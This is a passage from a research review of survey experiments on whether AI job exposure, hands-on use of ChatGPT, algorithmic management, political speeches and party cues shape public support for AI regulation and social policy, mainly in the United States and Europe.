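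Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Respondents who were worried about risk leaned more towards proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. So did people who expected AI to affect them personally, which gives some support to the occupational claim. People with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs leaned less towards safety, but were more in favour of giving authority to governments instead of technology companies.

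These findings do not rule out a party effect in the United States. Americans made up only 14% of the sample, and left and right mean different things in different countries, so an American divide could disappear in the average. The question was also so general that someone could agree AI requires regulation and still oppose every bill Congress considers. In the Annenberg survey, the parties were 22 points apart on whether government had done too little.

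Settling the question would take a large study because exposure scores are imprecise. Suppose workers' true exposure had a 0.10 correlation with support for a law, and errors in the published score halved this to 0.05. A survey would need about 3,100 workers, twice the Economic Innovation Group's sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting it (the usual approximation is (2.8 / correlation)²). A party gap of 20 points would be obvious in a survey of a few hundred people, so a researcher using an ordinary poll could easily conclude that only party mattered.

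## Does showing people that AI threatens their own job change the policies they want?

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who expected AI to affect them personally leaned towards rules that put safety ahead of innovation, but their survey can't show whether the expectation or the preference came first. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning some people to a treatment, such as trying AI or learning that it threatens an occupation, and comparing the policies they want with those that a control group, which doesn't receive the treatment, wants.

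The occupational claim holds only if the treatment makes people feel that their job is at risk and that feeling changes the policies they want. In most of the experiments so far, at least one of these steps has failed.

### Warnings about job loss

Early evidence went against the occupational claim. In a series of studies for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people information about the risk of automation, either in general or for their own job. According to Haslberger and colleagues, the information changed what people believed about the risk but not the policies they wanted.

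After ChatGPT's release, Zhang and Anil Menon tried again, using forecasts of when AI would be able to replace workers in professions from software engineering to nursing. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected such AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and a fourth read no date. Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated policies such as limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts together modestly raised worry about unemployment but left policy preferences essentially unchanged.

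Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, respondents rejected the early dates more than the idea that AI would take jobs, and those dates may seem more plausible now than in March 2024.

A weak warning could hardly have changed policy views much, even if people who worry about their jobs want different laws. If a warning made an extra 5% of people worry, and worried people were 20 points more likely to support a law, support would rise by 1 point (0.05 × 0.20). Researchers would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change on a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly. Menon and Zhang had about 610. Their result shows that a paragraph of forecasts doesn't create demand for new policies, but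 it provides little evidence about workers who watch AI take over their tasks.

Warnings also have little effect on people who already expected the risk. Golin and Rauh told workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation. This changed how much taxation and government handouts they wanted and made them more likely to say they would join a union, but it did not change their plans to retrain or switch occupation. The effects came mostly from workers who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought. On average, workers had put their chance of losing their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years at 35%, so the estimate must have reassured some of them.

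In Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), most respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Showing them scientific findings about the likely effects on the labour market reduced these concerns. It also moved demand for policy in opposite directions, depending on people's prior beliefs.

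None of these studies was designed mainly to measure support for regulating AI, and none separates self-interest from sociotropic concern as directly as Heinrich and Witko's experiment. They compared people who read news about routine or white-collar work with people who read something unrelated. If news about white-collar jobs were to raise support for regulation by 6 points among white-collar workers and by 2 points among everyone else, the 2 points would suggest sociotropic concern, since they could not come from fear for one's own job. The additional 4 points among white-collar workers would suggest self-interest.

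Only people who knew more about technology responded strongly. This may be because someone who understands what a language model does can more easily work out how it could affect an accountant's job. But the researchers could not randomly assign knowledge, and people who know a lot about technology also tend to have more education and more exposed jobs, so any of the three could explain their response.

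### A video of ChatGPT doing the worker's own task

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, with the political scientist Aina Gallego, tested a more vivid treatment in a survey of about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States who worked in 98 occupations directly exposed to generative AI. The treatment group watched a video of ChatGPT doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation.

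The researchers chose this design for two reasons. According to Anelli, in *What if you see it?*, workers displaced by earlier automation often didn't know where the risk to their jobs had come from, and a video makes the source clear. Gallego (2026) adds that earlier technology displaced low-skilled and routine workers and helped those in cognitive jobs, whereas generative AI reaches cognitive jobs. Political reactions could therefore come from different people than before.

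On average, the video made workers more optimistic about the technology's impact, but a substantial share felt more threatened. Threatened workers became more supportive of regulating technology and of redistribution, and felt warmer towards "backlash" parties. Optimistic workers became less supportive of regulation and redistribution.

An average can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose that 40% of workers feel threatened by a video and raise their support for a law by 9 points, while the other 60% feel encouraged and lower theirs by 6 points. The average change is zero (0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 6), so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the video had no effect. This could explain some of the earlier findings of no effect.

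The effect on redistribution is less certain than the effect on regulation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, summarise a 2025 manuscript of the same experiment, in which the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for classic redistribution. If the 2025 result pooled all workers, opposite shifts among them may have cancelled out, which could explain the difference. The analysis may also have changed between versions.

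Another problem is that the researchers randomly chose who saw the video, but not who felt threatened by it. Workers who already leaned towards regulation or distrusted technology companies may have been the most likely to feel threatened. The difference between threatened and optimistic workers could then reflect existing differences between them as well as their reactions to the video.

Even so, the videos produced the clearest support so far for the occupational claim, because a worker's view of what AI meant for their own job was associated with a change in the laws they wanted. Haslberger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gallego and others, which also found that people informed about technological risk wanted to slow technological change but did not want more compensation for those who lose out. People may prefer keeping their jobs to getting help after losing them.

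An automation tax or a measure to slow adoption is very different from AI safety legislation. None of these experiments appears to have included questions about laws on severe risks.

### Trying ChatGPT

Haslberger and colleagues let people use AI instead of telling them about it. In July 2023 they randomly encouraged 504 of their 1,041 British respondents to use ChatGPT on three tasks. The tasks were to improve an ill-tempered email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answer questions about a complex passage. The other 537 did the same tasks unaided.

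Before the experiment, the researchers registered predictions that people who used AI would fear more for their jobs, think worse of AI, and want more protection from the state. The first two predictions were wrong.

| Share who agree or think it likely | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |
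| I will lose my job because my technological skills aren't good enough | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |

The changes in the first two rows are small enough to be chance, and the other four are statistically significant. Using ChatGPT made people less supportive of government limits, the question closest to AI regulation. It also made them less afraid of AI as a threat to humanity, although rewriting an email gives no evidence about whether it is one. A good experience with a product seems to have improved people's view of AI in general.

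Yet the same people became somewhat more supportive of social policy. On a five-point scale, support rose by 0.21 for government-provided training, 0.14 for a government job guarantee, and 0.13 for a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed. Only the rise for training was clearly larger than chance would produce. In the version accepted by a journal in 2025, Haslberger and colleagues limit their main claim to "activating" policies, which help people into work.

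They attribute the combination to sociotropic concern. People who used ChatGPT expected to benefit from it, but also saw that it could hurt others and wanted the state to help those people. The average results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not measure concern for others, and two of their other findings count against it.

At the end of the survey, respondents wrote in their own words what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. The researchers first removed 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group that had been using it. Among the rest, those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about job losses and government help, and slightly more about AI's limitations. If using AI had made them worry about other workers, they should have written more about helping those workers.

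Fear and policy views also moved together within some groups, as they would if people were following their self-interest. Among people without a degree, using ChatGPT raised the share who feared losing their job for lack of skills from 6% to 14%, and their support for a job guarantee rose by 0.45 points. Graduates became no more afraid, and their support hardly changed. Men became slightly more afraid and their support for unemployment benefits rose by 0.28 points, while women became less afraid and their support for benefits fell by 0.29 points.

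These groups were small, with 213 non-graduates and 335 women, so some of the pattern may be noise. But it shows why an unchanged average level of fear doesn't rule out self-interest. Support for training is also ambiguous, because someone who has just discovered a useful tool may want the government to pay for training so they can learn more themselves.

The sample also limits what the experiment can show about the wider workforce. For technical reasons, YouGov had to recruit people who already had a ChatGPT account, and only about one in six of those it screened in the spring of 2023 had one. About 79% of respondents had a degree and 67% were men. Shop workers and cleaners who had never used a chatbot might have reacted differently.

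Timing also matters, because ChatGPT in 2023 could tidy up an email but could not do most of an office worker's job. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT was not yet deeply integrated into workplaces in mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk as AI improves and it becomes clearer who wins and who loses.

Busemeyer et al. found, by contrast, that survey respondents who fear losing their job to technology are more likely to want short-term protection, such as better unemployment benefits or a tax on robots, than spending on education or retraining. People who use technology regularly at work, have degrees and earn high incomes are more likely to favour investment in skills. Haslberger's respondents resembled the second group and also favoured training.

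Exposure to AI may even reduce demand for state help. Lall argues that people who expect AI to raise their wages will want less redistribution. He finds that workers in exposed occupations in Western Europe support redistribution and the left less, and the mainstream right more. By contrast, the British respondents placed themselves 0.33 points further left on an 11-point scale after using ChatGPT. They placed themselves right after answering the questions about social policy, so some may have chosen a position to match those answers.

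### Working for an algorithm

AI can also affect workers by managing them. In February 2023 researchers hired Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers first said whether algorithms should replace people in government decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and sending out police patrols. They could then do one of two further jobs, a dull one for $1 or a more flattering one for $3.

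The researchers randomly varied whether workers were told that an algorithm or a member of staff had chosen their job, and whether they got the better job. In fact, every worker had the same task, rating eight expert comments. Some rated comments that were mostly favourable to AI, some rated comments that were mostly critical of it, and the rest rated comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked them again about algorithms in government, and 1,502 answered.

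Having an algorithm as a boss did not change workers' views on government use of AI, even among those it had rejected for the better-paid job. Yet nearly three-quarters of the workers in the algorithm group correctly recalled that an algorithm had assigned their job, and they were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort than workers who thought a person had chosen.

The comments did change workers' views. Those who read mostly favourable comments were 12 points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, while those who read mostly critical ones were 8 points less likely. The comments had little effect on support for using AI in parole and restraining order decisions. Favourable comments also persuaded workers who had started out sceptical, so people were not simply picking out what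 they already believed.

Personal experience therefore influenced opinion less than general information about AI's effects on society did, which counts against the simple self-interest explanation. But the workers lost at most $2, and the questions were about decisions far removed from online piecework. Workers who lost a career to an algorithm, or who were asked about algorithms in hiring, might connect their experience to their opinions more readily.

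### Does party change the response?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from an experiment on automation that predates the current debate about AI. In *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (2023), Nicole Wu found that Democrats and Republicans favored different remedies in response to the threat of automation. Haslberger and colleagues cite her work alongside research on people who blame trade and immigration for harm caused by technology.

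If the same happens with AI, many people could fear for their jobs without sharing a demand for AI laws. Occupation would determine who is worried, but those workers would want different policies depending on their party. A Democratic and a Republican claims adjuster might both feel threatened by the same software, but the Democrat might want a stronger safety net and the Republican fewer foreign workers.

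Experiments on AI have found less evidence of party differences. The Mechanical Turk workers' initial views on AI in government did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Battiston and colleagues showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy fictitious political statements about automation and AI, and found that responses did not differ significantly by ideology. The statements shifted people's policy views without changing how likely they thought they were to lose their own job, which Battiston and colleagues interpret as sociotropic concern, meaning concern for society rather than for themselves.

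Most of the other studies offer little evidence about party. The main difference Heinrich and Witko found was between people who knew more about technology and people who knew less. Haslberger and colleagues measured left–right position only after people had used ChatGPT, and using it had changed that position, so they could not reliably test whether the left and right reacted differently. The video experiment measured feelings about parties as an outcome, and the warmer feelings towards backlash parties suggest that a job threat can change political loyalties, as well as those loyalties shaping how people respond to the threat.

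Detecting a difference in the effect between parties also takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect. Menon and Zhang had about 610 people in each group, so the margin of error for a forecast's effect on a yes-or-no question is roughly 6 points. If each group split evenly into Democrats and Republicans, the margin of error for the difference in the effect between parties would be about 11 points. Researchers could therefore miss a warning's effect on party differences even if it raised support for a law by 8 points in one party and not at all in the other.

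The dates of the experiments matter even more, because all of them took place before Democrats overtook Republicans in their concern about AI, and before Trump's second term gave partisans a president's AI policy to approve or disapprove of. The Mechanical Turk experiment ran in February 2023, Haslberger's in July 2023, Menon and Zhang's in March 2024, and Battiston's in October and November 2024. An experiment in late 2026 might find that Republicans discount warnings they would have accepted in 2023, but nobody appears to have tested this.

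### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers asked about policy minutes after the treatment, when people had just been thinking about AI and work. An effect is easier to find at that point, but it may not matter politically. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later, and by then the effects on policy views had disappeared. In the meantime, Americans had elected a president and the German government had collapsed, so respondents had other major news to think about.

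The comments about AI affected the Mechanical Turk workers for at least several days. The workers read the comments closely because their job was to rate them, and then they had to choose the most persuasive one and explain why. People who give reasons for a view may hold it longer than people who skim a paragraph in a survey.

A video of ChatGPT doing someone's own work is more memorable than a forecast, but it exaggerates the threat. It shows a task AI does well and leaves out the errors, the checking and the customers who insist on speaking to a person. Workers see those on the job, and they also hear colleagues, employers, unions and politicians explain what AI means for them. But a single video is also much less exposure than a year of watching AI take over more of one's tasks. Experiments so far could therefore overstate or understate the effect of AI at work on opinion.

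Feeling threatened may also make people less likely to act on their views. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research from the University of Vienna and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich. The more strongly people believed that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, the less satisfied they were with democracy and the less they took part in political debates about future technology. The researchers describe the link as causal. If they are right, a campaign that persuaded workers that AI would take their jobs could make them less likely to take part in the debate, even if they agreed with the campaign.

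A larger planned experiment could help separate personal from national concern. Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* sets out a design with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. Each participant watches one video of experts predicting AI's effects on the economy and another simulating a personal encounter with AI as a co-worker or competitor. Each video has a positive and a negative version. The team expects the experts to have more influence on broad goals for steering the technology, and the personal encounter to have more influence on concrete policies such as compensation. If so, workers' own experience of AI would increase support for unemployment benefits more than for laws on how companies develop AI.

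## Can politicians turn AI into a party issue?

In an election, politicians choose what people learn about AI, as researchers did in the job-threat experiments, and they can present it as an issue that separates their party from the other. Two large studies reach different conclusions about how well this would work. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues conclude in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that the divisions already exist and that politicians could easily use them. Battiston and colleagues showed people three political speeches about AI and found that two of them made people less willing to sign a petition about AI and moved their choices towards the middle.

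### Four sets of beliefs about who gains and who loses

Borwein and colleagues studied whom people expect AI to help and whom they expect it to harm. The polling firm YouGov asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would complement or replace workers, and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality. The survey ran in November 2023, according to Magistro (2026) in *Mapping the Mindsets*.

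The researchers sorted respondents with latent class analysis, which assumes the population contains a small number of hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. A computer finds the group sizes and probabilities that best fit the answers, then works out how likely each person is to belong to each group. The invented example below has two groups and three questions.

| Invented figures | Group 1 | Group 2 |
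|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Expect AI to replace workers | 20% | 80% |
| Expect AI to raise prices | 30% | 60% |
| Expect AI to lower wages | 20% | 70% |

Suppose someone expects AI to replace workers and lower wages, but not to raise prices. The chance that a random person belongs to group 1 and answers this way is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.011. For group 2 it is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.134. This person therefore has a 92% chance of belonging to group 2 (0.134 / 0.145).

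Borwein and colleagues found four groups. Complementers see AI as a tool that makes workers more capable, Substituters see it as a replacement for workers, and Uncertains don't know what to expect. Magistro describes the fourth group, Skeptics, as highly doubtful of AI's promised effects, but *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, a summary of her research by its funder, the Russell Sage Foundation, describes them as lacking decisive views. Skeptics who doubt AI's effects would be more useful to a politician trying to make AI a party issue than Skeptics without decisive views.

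People who saw AI as a threat favoured policies that delay job loss, such as automation taxes, AI regulation and limits on immigration, over policies that help workers adapt. People who saw AI as a complement to workers favoured retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. The two groups also voted differently, and the researchers describe voters as polarised along existing party lines.

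The survey is not enough to conclude that politicians could easily use these divisions. It can show that beliefs about AI line up with party, but not that a campaign would widen the gap, because nobody in the survey heard a politician's message. Party may also have shaped the beliefs. PsyPost suggests that voters adopt their leaders' view when they apply old political ideas to a new technology, which is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Latent class analysis also divides people into groups even when opinion varies smoothly, so four types of belief are not necessarily four political camps.

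The policies Substituters like also appeal to different parties. Republicans are more likely to support limits on immigration, and Democrats are more likely to want the government to regulate AI. Republican and Democratic candidates could both campaign on the fear that AI will replace workers but offer different remedies, much as Nicole Wu found with automation.

In 2023, Pew found Republicans 13 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but by 2026 Democrats were the more worried party. Any divisions in 2023 were not firm enough to determine which side each party would take.

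Magistro plans to track the four groups with four YouGov surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months. She will look at whether beliefs shift differently by party, occupational exposure and how much risk people see to their own job.

### Jobs, prices and offshoring

The 2023 survey also included a conjoint experiment, which Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* to compare generative AI with offshoring (moving jobs abroad). People judged invented scenarios that combined job gains or losses with higher or lower prices. These features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one mattered.

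In every scenario, people were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. This fits poorly with the claim that occupation shapes opinion on AI, since price changes affect people in every occupation. It also suggests that a politician who blamed AI for higher bills might persuade more people than one who blamed it for layoffs, though the experiment did not test political messages.

Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most clearly, while support among Republicans was more varied. Magistro and colleagues called this an emerging partisan divide, and it ran in the opposite direction from the one pollsters found in 2026. Because the comparison was with offshoring, part of the difference may have come from what each party thought of moving jobs abroad.

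Offshoring may also be easier to campaign on than AI. Leonardo Baccini of McGill University and his colleagues asked more than 3,500 Americans to read about layoffs caused by automation, offshoring or an ordinary bankruptcy. People were more likely to favour authoritarian leaders after reading about offshoring than about automation, even though automation tends to destroy more jobs (McGill University, *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders*, 2026). Battiston and colleagues cite similar work in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring or immigration. One possible reason is that voters can blame a foreign country for offshoring.

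### What three speeches did

Battiston and colleagues recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024, just before the American presidential election. Each person read one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or no speech. The optimistic speech promised new jobs and higher productivity, and the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons". The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised to promote the technology and protect workers. All three covered automation as well as AI.

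Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change in percentage points after each speech, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Speech | Want intervention, all countries | Want intervention, US | Willing to sign, all countries | Willing to sign, US |
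|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8 (n.s.) | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +0.8 (n.s.) | +2.4 (n.s.) |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. The table supports this for the optimistic and balanced speeches but not for the pessimistic one, which raised demand for intervention and left people as willing to sign as before. On these figures, campaigning against AI would not reduce mobilisation, while reassuring voters about it might demobilise some of them.

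The pessimistic speech even mobilised some groups. Among people over 65, it raised willingness to sign any petition by 6.7 points and willingness to sign the pessimistic one by 7.7. Among the roughly half of the sample in occupations with higher exposure scores, the pessimistic petition gained 2.9 points, mostly from the other petitions. This mildly supports the occupational claim, because exposed workers who heard a warning moved towards the petition that promised protection. But the researchers looked at a dozen subgroups, and a few differences of this size would turn up by chance.

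Stated willingness to sign is also a weak measure of action. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign, but only about 3% then did so on the website. Of those roughly 320 people, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

The researchers define polarisation by how many people choose the optimistic or pessimistic petition rather than the balanced one. Among people willing to sign, the optimistic speech raised the balanced petition's share by 3.9 points and the balanced speech by 6.1. This happened because the speeches mostly persuaded people who disagreed with them. The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among those who started out optimistic.

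Other messages without a party label have also moved opinion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which describing AI's environmental effects as positive lowered support for regulating AI.

### Why the two findings do not contradict each other

Borwein and colleagues measured whether beliefs about AI already differ by party, while Battiston and colleagues measured whether one speech makes people pick a more extreme petition. Voters could be divided by party and still move towards the middle when they hear an argument from the other side.

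The experiment assigned speeches at random, so pessimists were as likely as anyone else to read the optimistic one, which can bring people's views closer together. Voters in real campaigns mostly listen to their own side, which can drive their views apart. Suppose American Democrats heard only the pessimistic speech and Republicans only the optimistic one. Based on the American effects in the table, demand for intervention would rise by 6.3 points among Democrats and fall by 5.7 among Republicans, opening a gap of 12 points. Nobody would have to follow a party leader for this to happen, because people's ideology made no significant difference to how they responded.

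A single speech would not be enough. The effects on policy views had disappeared two months later. Respondents also had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, and voters rarely pay that much attention. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 8.9 points among people who made fewer than three mistakes on those questions, so inattention probably weakens the effect. Politicians would have to repeat the message for months, as campaigns do, and nobody has yet tested AI speeches over that long a period.

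The invented politician also had no party, so readers could not tell whether the speaker was on their side. The experiment is therefore a good test of arguments but a poor test of partisanship.

Few real politicians were making such speeches at the time. Battiston and colleagues counted the topics in party leaders' Facebook posts from 2020 to late 2025 and in the parties' latest election programmes, and found little about AI or automation. They suggest that parties held back because the public was fairly moderate and nobody knew who would gain or lose from AI. AI had low salience, meaning that it had little influence on how people voted or acted, whichever side they took. Their explanation fits the data, but they did not test politicians' motives.

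### Putting a party's name on an AI policy

Researchers could test directly whether party cues shape opinion on AI by describing one proposal, such as required testing of advanced models, and telling some people at random that Republican leaders support it, others that Democratic leaders do, and others nothing about either party. A survey of about 2,400 people, which is an ordinary size, would put 400 from each party in each version and give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect within a party. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI safety legislation.

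Trade agreements are a useful comparison because they are about as technical and unfamiliar to most voters as AI regulation. In *Uncertain Signals*, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the two parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement.

The Institute for Family Studies came closer to this with AI. The institute is a think tank that has publicly opposed preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state AI laws. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's survey of almost 6,200 Americans, which drew extra respondents from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah.

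One part of the survey tested statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. Among voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man". Fewer agreed with the optimists' statements. On Sam Altman's statement about faster scientific progress, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued for removing red tape, and 35% agreed while 21% disagreed. The investor Marc Andreessen called developing AI a moral obligation, and 32% agreed while 31% disagreed.

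The statements were anonymous, so these figures measure the appeal of the words, not the speakers. The statements are also hard to compare, because someone can favour moral discernment and enthusiastically support AI. The Pope's lead over Andreessen therefore doesn't measure opposition to AI. Still, a Republican senator's attack on AI did better than a Republican White House adviser's defence of it, so Republican voters were hearing more than one message from their own party.

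The second part did attach a party to a policy. Toscano and Stone asked people whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a candidate in their district, and randomly varied the candidate's party and one position on AI. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres.

Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Republicans' reactions to preemption varied by state. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters of both parties reacted very negatively to a Republican candidate who supported it, while Republicans in Democratic states favoured such a candidate. Nationally, Republicans were close to neutral.

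The question was about voting for a candidate, not whether the policy was good, so those results don't show how a party label affects people's own opinions. Toscano and Stone advise treating people's reports of changing their vote with caution. The comparison between groups of states needs extra caution, because the researchers added it after noticing that Republicans in their six chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere. The sponsor opposes preemption, so it would be useful for another pollster to repeat the poll.

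*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an online survey experiment, run from December 17, 2025, to January 4, 2026, in which some people read a warning that a chatbot favoured the party they opposed. As the title indicates, believing that the chatbot was biased made it less persuasive. The experiment shows that a party label can change how people respond to AI, though it did not concern AI laws.

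### What experiments on other issues suggest

Research on other policies suggests what might happen if the parties took opposite sides on AI. In Barber and Pope's experiment, many Republicans accepted a policy position, whether liberal or conservative, when told that Trump held it. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, found that when party leaders are polarised, their endorsements influence people more and the strength of the arguments influences them less. People also became more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

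Dislike of the other party could matter as much as loyalty to one's own. *Affect or Ideology*, an early working paper, looked at how people respond when they learn where each party stands. The effect of the other party's position varied with how people felt about the parties, not with their ideology. Those who felt much warmer towards their own party than towards the other reacted more negatively to the other party's position. If people respond the same way on AI, Trump's support for the industry could turn some Democrats against it even if Democratic leaders stayed silent.

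Republican voters, however, have not simply followed Trump on regulation. In a May 2026 poll that Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes, only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI. Dean Ball, who was lead author of the administration's AI plan before leaving the White House, told Politico that Republican voters were largely "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

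The White House favoured adding preemption of state AI laws to a military spending bill. In a November 2025 poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, voters opposed the idea by about three to one. Some may have objected to using a military bill for this purpose, whatever they thought of the state laws.

Polls that name the parties don't settle whether politicians can turn AI into a party issue. In December 2025, Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told respondents that Republicans wanted to put preemption in the same bill and that Democrats opposed this. Such a question can show the effect of the party names only if other respondents, chosen at random, answer a version without them.

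Republicans have also had no single position to follow. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed that policy. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed another order, on voluntary review of AI models. Shortly before that, a poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov found that 82% of voters favoured White House vetting of AI systems for safety and 4% opposed it (Mitchell, 2026, *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans*). With opposition that low, few Democrats can have objected to vetting on the grounds that a Republican White House would run it.

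Party cues could probably shift public opinion on AI more than they have so far. Voters know little about the policy details, but leaders, at least Republican ones, have sent mixed signals on regulation.

### Why did Democrats become more worried?

Researchers have thoroughly tested only one explanation for the party gap that opened in 2026, which is that the two parties' supporters differ in education and work. According to *The Politics of AI*, those differences account for the gap in AI use but not for the newer gap in fear of losing a job. Bloom and Makridis suggest that partisan beliefs are beginning to diverge, but that describes the remaining gap without explaining it.

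Axios suggests that age explains part of the gap between the parties, since younger voters lean left and fear that AI will take entry-level jobs. Its poll allows a rough check. Among Gen Z respondents, 42% expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% to 39% in the older generations, so Gen Z was about 6 points above the rest. Even if every Democrat belonged to Gen Z and no Republican did, age would produce a gap of only about 6 points, and the actual gap between the parties was 8. Both parties contain people of all ages, so age can explain only a small part of it.

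A third explanation is the change of president. The Washington Times (2026) notes that Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024 and that the split came with an administration that favours deregulation and building more infrastructure. Trust in the government to regulate AI fits this timing, as Republicans had overtaken Democrats on it within two months of the inauguration.

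It fits worry about AI less well, because the parties were about equally concerned in mid-2025 and the gap in expected job loss opened only in 2026. The University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", the same conclusion it had reached in 2022. This is weak evidence about when a party gap opened, because Wisconsin's figure for risk combined everyone who called AI at least somewhat risky, and a narrower question might have shown a gap.

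The administration's closeness to AI companies could explain the delay, if people needed time to notice it. Trump's order against state AI laws came just before Gallup's data first showed the party gap in job fears. But that gap comes from a single quarter's data, and much else happened in those months. The small party gap in Anthropic's reputation after its quarrel with the administration is another hint, but we can't tell from one company whether the quarrel caused it. Axios suggests that Trump's support for AI reassures Republicans, but that is conjecture. The idea that his support alarms Democrats is also conjecture, although the evidence on dislike of the other party makes it plausible.

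These explanations make different predictions. If Democrats are more pessimistic about everything under a Republican president, the gap on AI should resemble the gap on other economic worries. In Pew's July 2026 survey the AI gap was smaller than most, which fits general pessimism and gives no sign of a special reaction to AI. If the administration's closeness to the industry matters, the gap should be widest for the companies that people associate with the administration, and it should narrow for any company that falls out with it. Pollsters could check this with the reputation data they already collect if they also measured what people know about each company's relations with the White House.

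Commentators have also predicted how the parties will campaign. Leicht's *AI & Jobs* predicts that Democrats will run against AI and big technology companies over jobs, while Republicans defend their record with blue-collar job growth and good economic news. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes Trump's order against state laws as siding with industry against voters in both parties, and as a possible wedge issue. Neither includes data on whether such campaigns would change voters' minds. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies state legislators and bills and proposes four triggers that could make AI policy partisan.

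An experiment that ran from August 21 to November 1, 2026, could help explain how voters respond, but the researchers have not yet published results. According to the registration for *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, participants first say what they expect from AI. The researchers then randomly assign them to think about AI through different identities, one of them economic. Participants divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI, and rate policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. If thinking about their economic position changed what people gave and supported, politicians might be able to make occupation matter more by talking about people's economic position.

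## Does the pattern hold outside the United States?

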